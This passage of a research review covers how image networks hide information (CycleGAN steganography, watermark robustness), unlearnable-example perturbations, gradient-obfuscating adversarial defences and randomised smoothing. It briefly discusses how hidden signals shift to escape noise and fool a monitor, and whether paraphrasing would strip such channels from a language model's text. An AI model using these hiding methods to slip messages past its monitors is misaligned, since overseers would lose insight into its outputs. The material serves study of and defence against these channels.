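That condition often fails. *Distortion Agnostic Deep Watermarking* (2020) points out that these systems may generalise poorly to unknown distortions, but a system that generalises too poorly for an engineer's purposes can still carry hidden information. In *Meta-FC* (2026), Li, Chen and colleagues trained five watermarking networks on two kinds of blur and two kinds of pixel noise, then tested them on eight other alterations, including cropping, compression and large colour changes. With the usual training method, average accuracy ranged from about 79% to 95% across the five networks.

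Results varied widely around the averages. On one set of pictures, StegaStamp read 99.9% of bits after JPEG compression and 61.6% after a strong increase in colour saturation, while MBRS, another network, read 60.3% after compression and 99.7% after the colour change. No one could have predicted from the four training distortions alone which new one would cause the errors.

Li and colleagues improved the averages by 1 to 3 percentage points by holding out one distortion in each training step and rewarding the network for handling it. They concede that no training method can by itself guarantee resistance to completely unfamiliar attacks. The same results mean that someone trying to block a hidden message can't know without testing whether an unfamiliar distortion will work very well or hardly at all.

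### Whether the channel closes, narrows or moves

Shannon's formula implies that noise of realistic strength doesn't eliminate a channel by itself. The network may still stop using the channel during training if there is an easier way to lower the loss. With the microscope images, a network can pass on the mask by drawing every nucleus visibly, and faint noise hardly affects the drawn nuclei. This might be why Utz and colleagues saw no sign of hiding after adding noise. A street map has nowhere visible to put the colour of a roof, so the round trip still rewards any hidden trace of it.

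For the aerial photographs, training with noise probably reduced the amount of information G hid but did not eliminate it. Removing the faint shades still increased the error after this training, so G was probably still using some of them.

The hidden information can also move to a form that the noise doesn't affect. One of HiDDeN's simulations of JPEG deletes the finer patterns in a picture, keeping 25 of 64 components of its brightness and fewer of its colour. The decoder still learned to read the messages, so the encoder must have shifted them into the coarser patterns that remained. A monitor that checked only the finer patterns would then wrongly indicate that the hiding had stopped.

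None of the CycleGAN experiments rules out the possibility that a network trained with noise still hides information in its output. A better test would be to freeze the finished translator and train a new network to recover details from its maps that a map shouldn't contain, such as roof colours. If the new network did better than one trained the same way on real maps, the translator's maps would still be carrying hidden information in some form. Failure would be weaker evidence that nothing was hidden, because the new network might have missed the signal.

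Reducing the network's reason to hide information may be more reliable than adding noise. Chu and colleagues suggested giving the map an extra channel in which the network could openly store the missing details. Bashkirova and colleagues report that translations improved substantially when they gave less weight to reconstructing the more detailed kind of image.

Another option is to have an image generator make a new picture with the same content instead of distorting the original. Bistroń and Piotrowski argue that resistance to ordinary distortions doesn't obviously carry over to this, because the values that carried the message are gone. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to have another model reword its text, which can remove information that depends on the exact wording but not information carried by the meaning. The evidence from images doesn't show how well this works, so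 it would need to be tested on text.

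## What happens when noise is added to protect data or block adversarial inputs?

Bashkirova and colleagues added noise to CycleGAN's maps to stop the network from using a pattern too faint to see. Some methods for protecting personal photographs instead add a faint pattern so that a network will learn it rather than the photograph's content. Other protective methods make a trained classifier harder to fool by adding randomness when it is in use.

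### Photographs that teach a network nothing

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, wanted people to be able to post photographs that are useless for training a classifier. To keep the change invisible, they let each colour value move by at most 8 levels out of 255. Within that limit, they searched for the perturbations δ that make the training loss as small as possible:

minimise over the weights θ and the perturbations δ: average of loss(θ; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

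Here xᵢ is a photograph and yᵢ its label. This is a min-min problem, because the weights and the perturbations are both adjusted to lower the same loss. The program trains a network on the altered photographs for a few steps, then holds the weights fixed and adjusts the perturbations to lower the loss further. It repeats this until the network classifies almost every altered photograph correctly.

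An example whose loss is already near zero produces almost no gradient, so once a network has learned the added pattern, it gains little by also learning what a bird looks like.

Huang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, where guessing gives 10% accuracy. An ordinary classifier trained on the clean pictures reached 94.77% accuracy on new ones. When trained on the altered pictures, it reached 19.93% if each picture had its own perturbation and 16.42% if all pictures in a class shared one.

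### Why the network learns the pattern

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, gave each perturbation the label of its photograph and fitted a linear classifier, which only computes weighted sums of the pixels, to the perturbations alone. The classifier reached between 91.5% and 100% accuracy on perturbations made in five different ways, compared with 49.9% on the clean photographs. The perturbations are therefore almost linearly separable by class, and a network can learn them much more easily than it can learn to recognise objects.

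To test whether separability is enough, Yu and colleagues made perturbations from random numbers. They assigned each class a random corner of a high-dimensional cube and scattered the values for its pictures around that corner. Each value filled a square of 8 by 8 pixels. These perturbations reduced the classifier's accuracy from 94.69% to 13.54%. They took less than three seconds to make, compared with about an hour for Huang and colleagues' method. When every pixel had its own number, ordinary random cropping and flipping defeated the protection.

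Linear separability is sufficient in these experiments, but it isn't necessary. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) proposes an explanation based on mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Another test by Huang and colleagues gives more direct evidence that networks use the pattern. They added one class's shared perturbation to clean test pictures from other classes. When at least 80% of the training pictures had carried such perturbations, the network assigned roughly three quarters or more of these test pictures to the perturbation's class.

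Here the engineers want the network to exploit the added pattern, whereas an augmentation artefact is an accident. The photographs are protected only if the network uses the pattern.

### What random noise does instead

Adding independent random noise to each picture barely protects the data. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) reports 90.52% accuracy for a network trained on CIFAR-10 pictures with random noise. A network could memorise the noise on its training pictures, but that wouldn't help it classify other pictures in the same class.

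Drawing the noise once per class and reusing it for all 5,000 of that class's training pictures has a much larger effect, because the noise pattern then identifies the class. A rough calculation shows how easily a network could detect it. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. Suppose the noise shifts each one by a random amount of up to 8 levels, while the picture's own values vary with a standard deviation of 64. If a detector multiplies every value by the corresponding noise value and adds up the results, the total is about four standard deviations higher for a picture containing the noise than for one without it, although the noise cannot be detected from any single pixel.

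Even so, Huang and colleagues found that random noise per class gives only partial protection. The network learned useful features first, and its accuracy on clean pictures collapsed only after about 15 passes through the data. A developer who stops training before the collapse gets a usable classifier. The optimised perturbations worked from the start, probably because the program tunes them against a network that has only begun to train. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) also links early learning to effectiveness in its title.

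### When the protection weakens

The protection fails if training prevents the network from relying on the pattern. Adversarial training can do this by continually altering the training pictures to raise the loss. These changes can cancel an equally faint pattern, which makes it an unreliable cue. Huang and colleagues found that adversarial training on the protected pictures restored accuracy to about 85%. To counter this, *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) chooses perturbations that keep the loss low even under adversarial training, which turns the min-min problem into a min-min-max one.

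A network can also avoid the shortcut if it has already learned to recognise objects. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, tested Huang and colleagues' method on networks pretrained on ImageNet. After training on protected CIFAR-10 pictures, a pretrained network reached 61.82% accuracy, while one that started from random weights reached 16.42%. A pretrained network trained on clean pictures reached 84.10%. With another protection method, the pretrained network reached 82.72%, so that method gave almost no protection. As Li and colleagues replaced more of the pretrained layers with random ones, the protection gradually returned.

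They also developed a stronger method, BAIT, which ties each pattern to a wrong class, so that the pattern has to override what the network already recognises. This lowered the pretrained network's accuracy to 14.40%. Very strong JPEG compression raised it to 68.08%, not far below the 73.95% for clean pictures compressed just as strongly.

Even when the protection works, it may cover only one use of the photographs. Ye, Su and Qian (2025) found in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* that networks trained on protected pictures still did well at other tasks, such as dividing a scene into regions. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that even networks with poor accuracy had learned useful features, and that reweighting those features gave high accuracy.

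The protection also has little effect on a model's overall accuracy if many other people post clean photographs. When Huang and colleagues protected 80% of the pictures, the network reached 86.85% accuracy, compared with 84.30% when it trained only on the clean 20%, so the protected pictures contributed little. The protection can still help an individual. In a face recognition test with more than 10,000 people, the network recognised the 50 protected people 16% of the time and the others 86% of the time. But it could still judge well whether two photographs showed the same protected person, because it had learned how to compare faces from the photographs of everyone else.

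Some newer perturbations also impair what a network learns from unprotected images. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), a network trained on a clean half of a dataset reached 91.16% accuracy, and adding a protected half to the training data reduced its accuracy to 69.68%.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 works on unlearnable data and unlearning. They conclude that unlearnable data, like unlearning, often gives only shallow protection, which small changes to a model's weights can undo. They also warn that someone could use unlearning to remove the effect of the perturbations. Some formal bounds exist on what a network can learn from protected data, but they may be loose and cover only a limited set of models. Owners are at a disadvantage because they can't update a photograph that others have already copied, while training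 methods keep changing.

### Randomness that hides the gradient

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Attackers usually find the alteration by following the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels instead of the weights. Some defences therefore add randomness every time the classifier runs.

Suppose that a change to a picture lowers the score of the correct class by 0.1 per step on average, but the random part of the defence makes each measurement of that slope vary with a standard deviation of 1. A single measurement then has the wrong sign 46% of the time, so a search that relies on single measurements moves mostly at random. The randomness makes the weakness harder to find but doesn't remove it, because moving along the average slope still lowers the score.

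*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a major machine learning conference. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and better attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. One defence deleted activations at random while classifying, much as dropout does in training. Another randomly resized and padded each picture, and had kept 32.8% accuracy under its developers' strongest attack. Accuracy fell to 0% for both when Athalye and colleagues accounted for the randomness in their attacks, changing each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 256.

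Simple checks can often detect hidden gradients. For example, if an attack that never uses the gradient does more damage than one that does, this suggests the defence is hiding its gradients. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), a randomised defence kept 81.81% accuracy under a gradient-free attack and 76.63% under a gradient-based one, which is the expected order. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can pass five common checks of this sort even when its apparent robustness comes from hidden gradients.

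*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports the same problem in earlier random defences. Attacks that average over the randomness succeeded almost 80% of the time against one defence and about 70% of the time against two others. The paper's own defence, which randomly rescales the logits, held up better.

Other defences try to clean the input before classifying it. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested several that compress and rebuild the picture. One had relied on hidden gradients and failed under better tests, while those that rebuilt the most realistic pictures lost only a little accuracy. Another approach adds noise to the picture and removes it with a diffusion model. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that the resulting picture was further from the original than the altered input was, which counts against the obvious explanation that the process also removes the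 harmful change.

Researchers disagree about how much the randomness itself contributes to robustness. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) reports that several random defences were just as robust when made deterministic. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reports that diffusion defences lost most of their robustness when the attacker knew every random value in advance, but not when the attacker knew only the noise distribution. The papers used different tests, so both results may be right for the defences they cover.

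### A guarantee from averaging over the noise

Randomised smoothing doesn't depend on hiding anything. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of a picture, classify each copy and return the most common answer. Let p₁ be the probability of the most likely class under this noise and p₂ that of the runner-up. The answer is then certain to stay the same for any change to the picture smaller than

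R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. If σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R is about 0.64. A change of size 1 could shift one value across the whole brightness range, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each.

The guarantee holds because a small change only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies. The new cloud overlaps most of the old one, so the share of copies with a given answer can't change abruptly. In the worst case, a change of size d reduces the leading class's probability to

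Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − d/σ)

In the example, a change of size 0.3 leaves it at 75% or more, and it can't fall to 50% until the change reaches 0.64. This argument holds regardless of how the classifier works or how someone searches for the change. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) credits Cohen and colleagues with the first provably optimal guarantee of this kind. Earlier guarantees, some based on privacy theory, were correct but gave smaller radii than necessary.

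Obtaining the guarantee lowers accuracy. The table gives results for ImageNet, where an answer counts as certified only if it is both correct and guaranteed.

| Size of change | Correct and guaranteed | Correct on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows a larger radius but also destroys more of the picture. Certification is also slow, because sampling is the only way to estimate the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture, which took 110 seconds and left at most a 0.1% chance that the stated radius was too large. Classifying a picture without certifying a radius took only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the classifier gave no answer for 12% of pictures. The guarantee also doesn't cover changes that are large by this measure but look minor to people, such as a small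 rotation.

The underlying network has to recognise very noisy pictures, so Cohen and colleagues trained it with the same noise that the smoothed classifier adds in use. The network therefore adapts to that noise distribution, which does no harm because the noise is always present when the classifier runs.

Recent work mainly tries to reduce the computation that certification requires. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace most of the sampling with a calculation on the class probabilities. Their method needs no training with noise. It cut the computation per picture by a factor of almost ten and ran up to 494 times faster on small devices. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still builds on the original guarantee, in part because that guarantee applies to any classifier without modification.

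### Exploitation or mistaken measurement

Unlearnable examples work because a trained network exploits the added pattern, and the protection fails when the network doesn't need that pattern. But the networks that Athalye and colleagues tested with random resizing and deletion had not learned to hide anything. Their robustness disappeared under a better test, with no change to the weights, so the earlier figures were measurement errors.

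One of the other defences had both problems. It replaced each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, which blocks the ordinary gradient, and trained the network on adversarial inputs from a search method adapted to that encoding. The network reached 80% accuracy against that method but only 30% against a better one. Adversarial training without the encoding gave 47%. The test was too weak, and the network had also adapted to the weak method during training, so it would need retraining even after a better test revealed the problem.
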